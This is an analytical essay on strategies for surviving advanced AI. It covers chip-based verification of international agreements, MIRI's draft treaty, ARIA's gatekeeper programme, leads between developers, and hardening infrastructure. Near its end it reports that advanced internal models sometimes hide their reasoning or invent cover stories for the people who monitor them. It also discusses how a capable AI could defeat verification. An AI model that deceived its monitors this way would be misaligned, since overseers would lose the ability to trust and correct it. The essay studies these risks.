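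The receipts also rely on digital signatures, so a country that broke the cryptography behind them could forge receipts without touching a chip.

Rivals can rely less on the chip itself by taking measurements from outside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines devices that record random samples of the data passing between chips with sensors that log how much power the chips draw. Inspectors would also track samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. A rival that cheated would have to fool all of these checks at once. They may still not be enough if the rival has help from highly capable AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that resists such AI.

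### MIRI's draft agreement

The halt that MIRI's governance team called for in 2025 would use whatever verification is available. In November that year the team published a full draft treaty, with commentary on each article: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has the following main rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to train an existing one further.
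- Training runs above 10^22 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present.
- Within 120 days, each country moves every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored buildings.
- Factories may make AI chips only if monitors can track each one.
- Countries also ban research that would make powerful AI easier to train.

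The 10^24 limit is slightly below what some near-frontier models of 2025 required. A country may withdraw with a year's notice, but must first give up or disable its large groups of chips. The draft mentions a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install kill switches in each other's data centres.

Most of this could start with inspectors and existing tools:

| What countries need to check | How they could check it now | What verified technology would add |
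|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, power use, intelligence and site visits | Chips that prove their approximate location |
| Where new chips go | Monitors at the few factories that make them | A secret key that identifies each chip |
| Whether declared chips do forbidden training | Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work | Signed receipts, enforced limits and fewer inspections |
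| What a permitted model can do | Supervised access to the model | Tests that keep the model and the questions secret |
| Whether anyone does forbidden research | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Almost nothing |

Inspection is easier because so few companies control the supply of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspectors could also require owners to connect their chips with slow cables, which are good enough for running a finished model but not for training a large one with 2025 methods.

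The research ban matters because the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21, which 16 H100s could perform in three days. Data centre inspections would not catch a training run that small. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on there being few people able to do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because people can think and write away from monitored chips.

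The treaty comes in stages. In the first, the United States and China would make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start research on verification. In the second, they would set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The treaty would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages would use the time gained to solve alignment and other problems, and eventually build superintelligence safely.

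### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

The United States and China have so far taken a few early steps. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At a summit that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The White House announced that they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

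They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

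The military promise would be especially hard to verify. A chip in a drone could record that somebody pressed a button, but not whether they had thought about the decision. Petrie and colleagues also see no easy way to ensure that an army would not replace the chip once a war began. A limit on training is much easier to check, but the two governments have not announced one.

### Is verification or political will the tighter limit?

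For now, a lack of political will limits these agreements more than a lack of technology. The United States and China could declare their largest data centres and admit inspectors without new chips. Scher and colleagues thought their proposed treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the political will for it did not exist. A year later, Trump was still rejecting global rules, and ARIA had judged that consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

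A simple model by Petrie and colleagues also suggests that verification does not have to be perfect. An agreement is stable if others would discover cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning at 75 per cent or less, the countries see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development, and they don't think winning is more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. At these limits, cheating roughly breaks even. If the agreement is worth 1 and losing the race is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. Better verification affects only the first condition, because the other two depend on what leaders believe and want.

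Still, political will partly depends on verification. As in the stag hunt, a leader who fears AI but expects the other side to cheat has a good reason to refuse an agreement. An accident could also change leaders' minds within weeks, but Scher and colleagues expected chips secure enough for remote monitoring to take another two to five years to develop, and knew of no significant recent progress towards them. Governments would then have to rely on inspectors, and verification could quickly become a bigger obstacle than political will. Verification also gets harder as models improve. Inspectors can distinguish a large training run from ordinary use fairly easily, but once finished models can do dangerous research themselves, inspectors would have to examine what every model is being asked to do.

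### Who would control the chips?

Hardware that can stop a forbidden training run can also stop a political opponent's work. If chips need a new update every three months, whoever signs the updates can disable a country's AI within three months. Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that many versions concentrate power and centralise AI development. He thinks any world body with a monopoly on force would be especially dangerous, even if it made AI much safer.

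Petrie and colleagues admit that such a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest that several major states should have to approve every rule, so that no single state could use the chips against the others. This protects the states that hold the signing keys more than it protects anyone else. In MIRI's draft, the council that runs the agreement starts with only the United States and China. Both have a veto, but smaller countries do not, and neither do citizens whose governments agree on a rule that harms them.

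Another reply is to build chips that report their activity but never block a computation. Petrie and colleagues argue that these would give states no new means of coercion, and that a determined state can already watch its people closely. But a government could still compel owners to hand over the reports, and making surveillance easier usually leads to more of it. Davidad's original proposal went further, with chips that would enforce their rules without revealing their location or activity to anyone, and would reject any later rule requiring them to report. He and his co-authors now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions, because they don't know how to define a forbidden rule precisely enough and they think early chips would need occasional inspections.

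Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. Someone who expects it much later would accept the monitoring now to avoid a concentration of power that may be decades away.

Chips that only report are less open to abuse than chips that other governments can switch off. Reporting alone can be enough in a stag hunt, where each country wants to comply if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by racing even when it sees its rival complying, so reports would have to trigger sanctions or force, or the countries would have to accept chips that can be switched off.

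## Competitiveness: who must be ahead, who must pay and who must agree

A plan can deal with rival AI developers through a treaty, by staying ahead of them, as MIRI's 2017 plan proposed, or by offering them a way of using AI that they would all accept, as davidad's did. The hardening programmes depend little on rival developers but heavily on the people who run waterworks and power stations. People discussing "competitiveness" often treat these demands as one, although a plan can meet one and fail another.

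| Plan | Must the project be ahead? | Must buyers prefer it? | Who must agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive act | Yes, by longer than the safety work and the act will take | No, if it has enough money to finish | Nobody beforehand, but everyone lives with the result |
| AI behind gatekeepers | No, if its rivals hold back too | Yes, or developers will return to unrestricted AI | All the leading developers, or the governments above them |
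| Hardened infrastructure | Not of other developers, but defenders must keep ahead of attackers | Yes | A great many owners, though the plan can survive some refusals |

### How long a lead is long enough?

Suppose that a careful project learns how to build AGI, and a careless rival will learn the same thing some time later. The careful project must make its AGI safe enough to use, and then use it to end the acute risk period. It succeeds only if:

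safety delay + time to perform the act < lead

In an invented example, a company called North could build an AGI 14 months before its rival, South. North needs 9 months to make the AGI safe and 4 months to perform the act, so it finishes after 13 months, with 1 month to spare. But if an employee leaves for South with some of North's key ideas and saves South 5 months, the lead drops to 9 months. South then has its own AGI on the day North finishes its safety work.

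North would not know these numbers in advance either. Suppose the safety work is equally likely to take 6, 9 or 12 months, the lead is equally likely to be 10, 14 or 18 months, and the act always takes 4 months. North then succeeds in only five of the nine combinations, even though it would succeed if the middle estimates were right. South may also speed up if it hears what North intends, as Critch warned.

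In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky gave a rough estimate in November 2017 of the lead a project would need. He expected that for at least a year the project's AGI would not be safe enough for even a minimal act, although anyone who had the code could remove its safeguards and destroy the world. He therefore wanted a lead of more than a year, and called two years adequate. A two-year lead would leave at most a year for the act.

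He also guessed that someone with the project's key ideas could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. A thief skips the safety work and most of the research, so even a long lead over ordinary competitors gives little protection if the ideas are stolen.

A lead doesn't help a project that has no decisive act to perform. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky later said that a handful of coordinated projects could do nothing to stop somebody else from building AGI "3 months or 2 years later", so on his view no lead would be long enough. He thought the same of major governments, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

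### The project MIRI was looking for

MIRI (2017) first called a project that could carry out its plan "strategically adequate", and later changed this to "operationally adequate". Yudkowsky graded projects on six conditions. The lowest grade, "token", shows how little he thought some organisations were doing:

| Condition | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in charge are not against the whole idea of aligning AGI | Everyone up to the board understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may erase the AI to stop its release |
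| Secrecy about research | Staff may keep some ideas to themselves | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people know only what their work requires |
| Security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Nobody openly praises dictatorship | Leaders have an explicit long-run goal that serves everyone, and don't act on every idea that seems good to them |
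| Attitude to alignment | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI won't automatically obey them | A person who can invent new safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited authority |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computers to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

In 2017 MIRI knew of no project that met all its conditions, and Yudkowsky wrote that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had "literally zero projects" to join. He considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for a two-year lead, but it fell short on other conditions.

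Companies cannot easily fix this by merging. A merger combines their researchers and computers, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the new project gets the weaker partner's secrecy and security. If one company screens its staff and the other doesn't, the merged company will have unscreened staff.

The condition about attitudes to alignment is the hardest to apply. Yudkowsky thought that organisations without the right attitude could not recognise it in others, and that in practice a project would have to trust him or Soares. He did not rule out a project led by Christiano. He may have been right about who understood the problem, but a government or an investor has no independent way to check, and anyone who already doubts MIRI's views will also doubt its choice of experts.

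*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a follow-up to MIRI's post, explains that "trustworthy command" includes a promise by non-technical leaders not to interfere if the technical leaders need to abort the project. This is a lot to ask of a company's owners, since aborting the project could mean giving up most of what they own.

The rest of the world would not have to agree to anything beforehand, but would then have to accept monitoring and restrictions by the operators of the first task AGI. Yudkowsky expected this AGI to be much weaker than a superintelligence and unable to defend against one, so its operators would have to watch every other project and veto dangerous uses of AGI anywhere. They could, for example, refuse to let anyone upload a human mind or improve human intelligence. Bad or narrow-minded leaders could do permanent harm with that veto even if their project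 had the required lead, so the lead was only one of six conditions.

### What anyone knows about leads in late 2026

Public rankings of AI models no longer show how far ahead the leading companies are. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She does not estimate either company's lead in months.

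The limited evidence suggests that the two are close. Their big mathematical results came about a month apart, and each had found weaknesses in cryptography by early December. This timing would be a strange coincidence if one were two years ahead.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by the length of the lead available. He assumes that a leading company acting alone has 2 to 9 months, that a lead secured by the US government lasts 1 to 3 years, and that strong international cooperation provides about 10 years. If these planning assumptions are roughly right, a company would need government help to meet Yudkowsky's minimum of one year, so the decisive act would require political support as well as a technical lead.

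The withheld models also show that having a powerful AI first is different from being able to use it. According to Mills's sources, researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders think researchers will find one, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A company in this position is ahead of everyone who lacks such a model, but it can't know whether its lead is long enough because it doesn't know how long it will have to delay for safety.

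A company that holds a model back loses sales but need not lose its lead, because its own researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both companies therefore already accept some delay for safety, but several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first.

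### The tax on AI behind a gatekeeper

Davidad's plan did not require any developer to be ahead, but it did require the leading developers to accept a safety tax together. Kolly and Segerie listed a "high alignment tax" first among their criticisms. They thought major laboratories would have to agree to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and for longer if simulating the world took a lot of computing. The plan relied on AI close to AGI to write the world model, so the laboratories would have to stop when the next model was worth the most to them.

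Davidad gave two reasons why laboratories might join. He expected different parts of the system to suit different laboratories' strengths, which would make a joint programme like the International Space Station more natural than a race to build one machine. He also thought that leaders who believed even the winner of a race might die would find it easier to give up the race if they knew how the result would be governed. His timetable had laboratories making formal commitments by 2028 and an international consortium forming by 2029.

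Others doubted that he could get this agreement. One reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's article was sceptical that the tax was politically feasible, even if everything else in the plan worked. One of the article's two writers later concluded that international coordination was an even bigger bottleneck than they had thought.

#### Where the 5 per cent comes from

In ARIA's original thesis, Dalrymple set out two conditions under which it would make sense for every major player to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The wait until unrestricted AI became safe had to be shorter than 15 years, and during it, AI behind gatekeepers had to provide more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. The often-mentioned 5 per cent is therefore a minimum that applies only during the wait, though some have taken it to mean that safe AI would be worth only a twentieth as much as unrestricted AI. Dalrymple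 hoped for more, and marked 16.9 per cent for 10 years as the result of a successful programme.

His appendix explains the reasoning. Money that arrives later is worth less, and he discounts it by 5.33 per cent a year, the US interest rate at the time. If players get a fraction a of the normal value for T years and all of it afterwards, the share they keep is:

share kept = a × (1 − g^T) + g^T, where g = 1/1.0533

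If the players collect 16.9 per cent of the value during a 10-year wait and all of it afterwards, they keep 66 per cent of the value of the whole future. If they collect 5 per cent during a 14-year wait, they keep 51 per cent. A 95 per cent tax during that wait therefore takes about half of the value of the whole future.

Dalrymple then compares two players who each choose between gatekeepers and ordinary AI development. He assumes that ordinary development has a 50 per cent chance of ending in a disastrous accident that leaves both players with nothing, against 0.6 per cent with gatekeepers. A player who loses an unrestricted race that ends safely keeps only a tenth of the winner's prize. A player who uses gatekeepers while the other doesn't has a 5 per cent chance of winning. With the 66 per cent figure, a player can expect:

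| | Rival uses gatekeepers | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses gatekeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player does not | 0.51 | 0.28 |

This is a stag hunt like Carlsmith's. A player should choose gatekeepers if it is more than about 57 per cent confident that its rival will too. That confidence is harder to reach with several rivals. If six companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all six comply is only 53 per cent.

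The minimum leaves very little margin. At exactly 5 per cent, with Dalrymple's other numbers, gatekeepers stop being worthwhile if the wait is longer than about 14 years.

The assumption about accidents matters more than the 5 per cent, because players who do not believe in the danger will find almost any safety tax too high. Even with the better figure of 16.9 per cent for 10 years, the agreement holds only if the players think ordinary development has at least about a 34 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If they think the chance is 10 per cent, a player who races against a restrained rival can expect a payoff of 0.89 instead of 0.66, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

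Delay also affects governments and companies differently. A government can wait ten years for most of the benefit. If it discounts the future at only 1 per cent a year, the wait reduces the total value by about 8 per cent. A company with debts on its data centres has to make payments this year and can't use income that will arrive in 2036, so the yearly figure describes its position better than the total does.

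#### When the safe product is the better one

The safety tax also depends on what buyers would use instead. A grid operator's alternative to a verified AI controller is the control software it already has, not an unrestricted chatbot. It won't replace software that works with an AI that might black out a city. A guarantee could be what makes the AI worth buying, so the safety tax could be negative. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple chose possible applications where unreliability was keeping AI out. He thought guarantees would be worth much less in entertainment, media, advertising or sales.

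He particularly wanted to test the objections that a provably safe AI could not compete with an ordinary one, and that nobody would use it even if it could. To answer the first, a team would train a controller for a complex system and show in simulation that it had a proved limit on risk and still outperformed controllers without one. To answer the second, an organisation would have to use such a system in its real operations. ARIA cancelled the main phase of both strands before either test could take place.

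Some smaller projects continued. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. This helps find out what buyers want, but it does not show that they would choose a verified AI.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA made the change in three steps between November 2025 and May 2026. In November it was about to choose a team to develop AI systems for its gatekeeper. Dalrymple told ARIA in an interview that he had come to think the programme would probably reject every applicant. Each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would arrive "by default". When he mentioned this, ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't stop the selection at once, and they did, although applications were about to close.

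That freed £18m, about 30 per cent of the programme's £59m budget. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and widened the tools' purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send over the internet data they once sent over dedicated wires.

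Early in 2026 ARIA also reviewed its applications. It had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper with much less risk than through a general-purpose chat service. This mattered if developers might otherwise withhold AI with dangerous uses from the public, but ARIA's programme page says that progress since then had disproved the hypothesis that such AI might not become openly available. ARIA dropped its planned call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

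In May 2026 Ammann published the new thesis, which put resilience first because timely agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA has since given £22m to eight cybersecurity projects, according to its programme page, although its funding page still listed an announcement for early December.

When ARIA changed its thesis, it gave up a way to end the acute risk period, which was to show that gatekeepers work, convince the major players, and let them all wait safely together. Better software may reduce the damage that a dangerous AI can do, but it does not restrain the AI or give its developers a reason to slow down. ARIA also gave up the chance to measure the safety tax on a real product.

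It kept the machine-checked proofs that make gatekeepers possible, and it did not conclude that gatekeepers cannot work. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She expects working examples to change what engineers and regulators believe is achievable. A government that has seen verified AI run part of a power grid might one day impose requirements that developers would not accept voluntarily.

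The new course is more realistic for a programme of this size. Its £59m can fund useful tools whether or not anyone else cooperates, but it would not have been enough to pay the leading developers to give up even a small part of their income.

### Who pays for hardening?

A verified firewall protects a water company whatever OpenAI, Anthropic or their Chinese rivals do, so frontier developers don't have to slow down and nobody has to check whether they have. Dalrymple even expected them to help. ARIA planned to publish its tools, and he thought companies would want to use them in training because a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests.

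The costs fall instead on the owners of infrastructure, who may have little reason to pay. In another invented example, a water company has a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that would cost it £5m and its customers and neighbours another £45m. A verified gateway would prevent the attack but costs £300,000 a year to install and maintain. On average, it would save the company £100,000 a year (2 per cent of £5m) and everyone together, including the company, £1m (2 per cent of £50m). The company therefore decides not to buy it, although the benefit to society is more than three times the cost.

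If the law made the company liable for all the damage, as Buterin suggested for equipment that an AI hijacks, its expected loss would rise to £1m and the gateway would pay for itself. But if the company's assets are worth only £10m, it would go bankrupt before paying more than that, so its expected loss is only £200,000 and it still won't buy the gateway. Liability works for small companies only if they also have to carry insurance. The insurer would then pay for the damage from an attack and could charge more to customers without a gateway.

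Courts would also have to work out whose equipment the attacker had used and whether better software would have stopped the attack. That is difficult when an attack passes through several companies' systems, and the case would end years after the decision not to buy that software.

Governments can act earlier through *procurement*, the rules for what public bodies buy. A rule that every new pump controller must come with a machine-checked proof would create a market for such controllers, and suppliers might then also sell them to private companies. The rule has to specify what must be proved, because a supplier could meet a badly written one at little cost by proving some trivial property.

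Ammann points out that verified software is useful to an institution only if people who didn't produce it are willing to rely on it. Dickson's worry about whether a proof describes the machine being sold applies to regulators as well as buyers, and a supplier may not want to show anyone its code. If a regulator accepted such proofs in place of months of testing, suppliers would save money by providing them, and that might persuade more of them than appeals to public safety would.

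Rules for new purchases don't cover old equipment. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, only 15 per cent will have been replaced after three years. Owners could put a verified gateway in front of the old machines much sooner, but someone first has to find out what each machine sends and receives, and an operator who gets this wrong may cut off the water supply. Many owners would reasonably prefer a known system with possible flaws to a secure one that nobody at the plant has used.

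Sharing components makes the price less of an obstacle. If a team spends £3m on a verified gateway and a thousand companies use it, the development cost is £3,000 per company, though each must still pay for its own installation. ARIA's tools are open source by default, which makes them easier to share, but the programme ends in 2027 and Ammann has not yet settled who will maintain them afterwards.

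Hardening is less vulnerable to holdouts than an agreement on gatekeepers. One large developer that rejects gatekeepers can create the danger that all the others adopted gatekeepers to avoid, whereas a water company that rejects a firewall mostly endangers its own customers and the systems connected to it. Attackers will move on to the companies that have done nothing, but this gives those companies a growing reason to act.

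### Borrowing the ability to write proofs

ARIA changed course on the assumption that general frontier models would soon write proofs well enough. They now mostly do, as the work on xv6 and the Riemann hypothesis showed, although they still could not complete the hardest projects in the Vero test. Even so, no programme with £18m would have trained a better prover than the leading companies did.

This removes one of the problems Dalrymple set out to solve. People who want verified software no longer need a specialised AI that can keep up with frontier models, because they can use the frontier models themselves. Each time a company improves its models for commercial reasons, verification also gets cheaper.

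But the defenders now depend on companies they don't control. Mills reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, they will decide which outsiders may use the best provers. They might give access to people who protect critical infrastructure, and attackers would find it harder to get such models. But a water company's supplier would have to use a weaker public model, while a thief or an escaped AI might have a better one.

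If training were halted, as MIRI now wants, the defenders could still use existing models, which can already verify some useful components, and they would have more time to do so. But they would lose the further fall in cost that a continued race would have brought.

Trusting the models is the harder problem, because the experts also want their help with specifications, where errors can get past the proof checker. Ammann leaves open whether frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or make up a cover story for the people who monitor them. The model that is best at finding proofs may therefore be a poor choice for writing the specification. Teams can use an older, better understood model instead and have people check its work, but this makes specifications slower and more expensive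 to write, while proofs keep getting cheaper.

ARIA originally planned to develop its own proof-finding AI inside a secure institution. Defenders now have the same public models as everyone else, including attackers, and have to get more out of them than attackers do.

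## Time: how long each strategy has and how long it needs

Defenders who make better use of AI than attackers can still fail if they start too late. A plan for surviving advanced AI runs against three clocks, which people tend to merge into the single question of when AGI will come:

- *Arrival* is the time until somebody builds an AI that could cause a catastrophe.
- *Spread* is the time from then until many others have one too, including careless and hostile people.
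- *Duration* is the time for which a protection has to keep working.

MIRI's plan required researchers to settle on understandable designs well before advanced AI arrived. It also required the project building the AI to finish its decisive act before the technology spread. Hardening infrastructure can begin now and has no single deadline, but it has to reach many systems and stay in place for as long as anyone might attack them.

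### The years MIRI thought it had

In 2017 MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but their combined estimate gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built it by 2035. The staff had recently moved some probability to earlier dates, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human players without any new conceptual breakthrough.

They thought that if AGI came early, it would probably resemble the machine learning of the time, and few important new developers would have time to appear. The first expectation has held up well, but the second was only half right, because Anthropic, now one of the leading companies, was founded in 2021.

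The December plan needed many of those years because researchers had to find understandable designs first to avoid what MIRI called "long, multi-year delays". They would have about 18 years for this if AGI arrived in 2035, but only ten if it arrives at the end of 2027. MIRI spent about three of those years on an approach it later judged to have largely failed.

### Three months to two years

Several years of delay would be tolerable if nobody else could build AGI in the meantime. In a written conversation with Ngo in September 2021, Yudkowsky expected that, in the best case, only a very few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and they could still decide not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. After that, he expected, too many people would have the code, and one of them would end the world by turning up the AI's intelligence.

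This period differs from the lead that a careful project needs over its closest rival. If that rival is careless, the project has only as long as its lead lasts. If the first few groups all hold back, the project has until AGI spreads beyond them.

Either way, the decisive act has to happen within this period. A project whose design wasn't meant to be aligned would need several years to make it safe, longer than the period lasts even in Yudkowsky's best case. A project that chose an understandable design early might need only about a year of extra safety work, but that would still be too long if the period lasted three months.

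But the act doesn't have to solve alignment. Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested that the act could be using an AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and that both are more dangerous than engineering tiny machines. He would rather first use that engineering ability to stop AGI from spreading, and work on alignment afterwards.

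How much time an act gains depends on how quickly its effect wears off. Suppose it removed 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the most that Buterin would want to cut in an emergency. If the number of operations needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, then after a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100) the remaining 1 per cent could do what all of it could do before the cut. New chips would shorten this period. To gain decades, the project would also have to restrict chip factories and research for that long, which would require a lasting institution.

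The evidence on how quickly AI capabilities spread fits the lower half of Yudkowsky's range. Casper and Mindermann found that models with public weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best ones. Companies could lengthen this lag by keeping their strongest models to themselves, but a theft could end it in a day.

### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive leave far less time than MIRI's did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They work at the AI Futures Project,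 which produced the AI 2027 scenario.

The forecasters' biggest reason was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI might account for 80 per cent of the acceleration. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold, so its estimate is a weak basis for an exact date. The forecasters' different methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

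*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), an earlier check by two of the same forecasters, supports a slower timetable. It found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay this further unless AI made up the difference.

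Forecasts have changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much", and Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, they all thought it likely in 2027. Another such change could go in either direction, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

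These dates leave little time for MIRI's original plan. A new kind of AI, understandable from the start, would have to overtake today's systems within one to three years. A leading company might hope to save time by giving the safety work to AI systems that could do several years of research in a few months, but it would have to trust those systems first, and Lifland and colleagues think no company is on track to align them. They also expect that if a company trains such a superhuman researcher soon, China will be able to steal the training method and perhaps the system itself. The company would then have almost no time as the system's only user.

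### Hardening can start early but is never finished

Supporters of hardening do not need to know when AGI will arrive. A verified gateway protects a water company from ordinary criminals as soon as somebody installs it, and each further installation adds some protection. A decisive act, by contrast, may achieve nothing if it is only 90 per cent complete when a careless rival finishes its AGI.

The difficulty is reaching enough systems. In a simple model, owners replace 20 per cent of the remaining exposed systems each year. After three years, 0.8^3, or 51 per cent, are still exposed. Other rates give these results:

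| Share of remaining systems replaced each year | Exposed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 73 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 80 per cent | 51 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 13 per cent | 3 per cent |

To get down to 10 per cent within three years, owners would have to replace about 54 per cent of the remaining systems every year.

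Owners also have to maintain the protections they install. Suppose that 5 per cent of protected systems lapse each year, because a supplier stops supporting them or an administrator weakens the rules. If owners replace 20 per cent of exposed systems each year, 54 per cent of all systems are still exposed after three years, and the share never falls below 20 per cent. At that level, the systems newly protected each year and the systems that lapse each equal 4 per cent of the total. If safety requires getting the exposed share below some threshold, better maintenance may matter more than faster installation.

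### How quickly owners fix flaws that attackers are using

These rates are invented. The best measurements come from patching, where an owner installs a small update to fix a known flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) measured how long such flaws stayed open, using more than a billion records from customers of the security company Qualys. In 2025, 35 per cent of instances (one flaw on one system) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 per cent the year before.

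The curve also departs from the simple model, in which owners always fix the same share of what remains, because some owners act within days and others hardly act at all. About 47 million of the year's 527 million instances, or 9 per cent, had no near-term prospect of a fix. If owners had kept up the pace of the first four weeks, at most a few thousand would have been left after a year. The early success of a hardening programme is therefore a poor guide to its final result.

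Organisations did worse by another measure. In 2025, they completely fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws, down from 38 per cent, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The two sets of figures probably differ because one counts instances and the other counts complete fixes. A company that patches 99 of 100 affected machines has closed 99 instances but has not completely fixed the flaw.

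Abbasi reports that owners closed more instances than ever before, but the number they had to deal with had grown 7.7-fold in four years. In 2025 they patched 64 million instances before CISA listed the flaw, 30 per cent more than in the previous year, though this was a smaller share of the total. Qualys sells software for this work, so it stands to gain from Abbasi's conclusion that companies need to automate it. The figures also predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and the load has grown since.

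These rates are probably too optimistic for most hardening, because the patches already existed, were usually free, and fixed flaws that attackers were exploiting. A water company that installs a verified gateway has to buy it, test it and perhaps interrupt the supply to prevent an attack that may never come. The exception is a verified component that arrives as an ordinary update. If the developers of a widely used SSH server replaced the part that faces the network with a verified one, owners might install it about as quickly as they install patches.

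Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for replacing old equipment or for switching to post-quantum cryptography. The date Anthropic and OpenAI have set for their own switch is a poor guide to when other owners will switch, because both are rich software companies that understand the danger. Many other owners still run systems that their manufacturers no longer support. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls this "doing tech on the cheap" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

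### ARIA's timetable

ARIA turned to software partly because of time. In November 2025 Dalrymple told ARIA that shorter timelines meant the programme had to have an impact sooner, and that people get feedback much faster in information technology than in physical systems.

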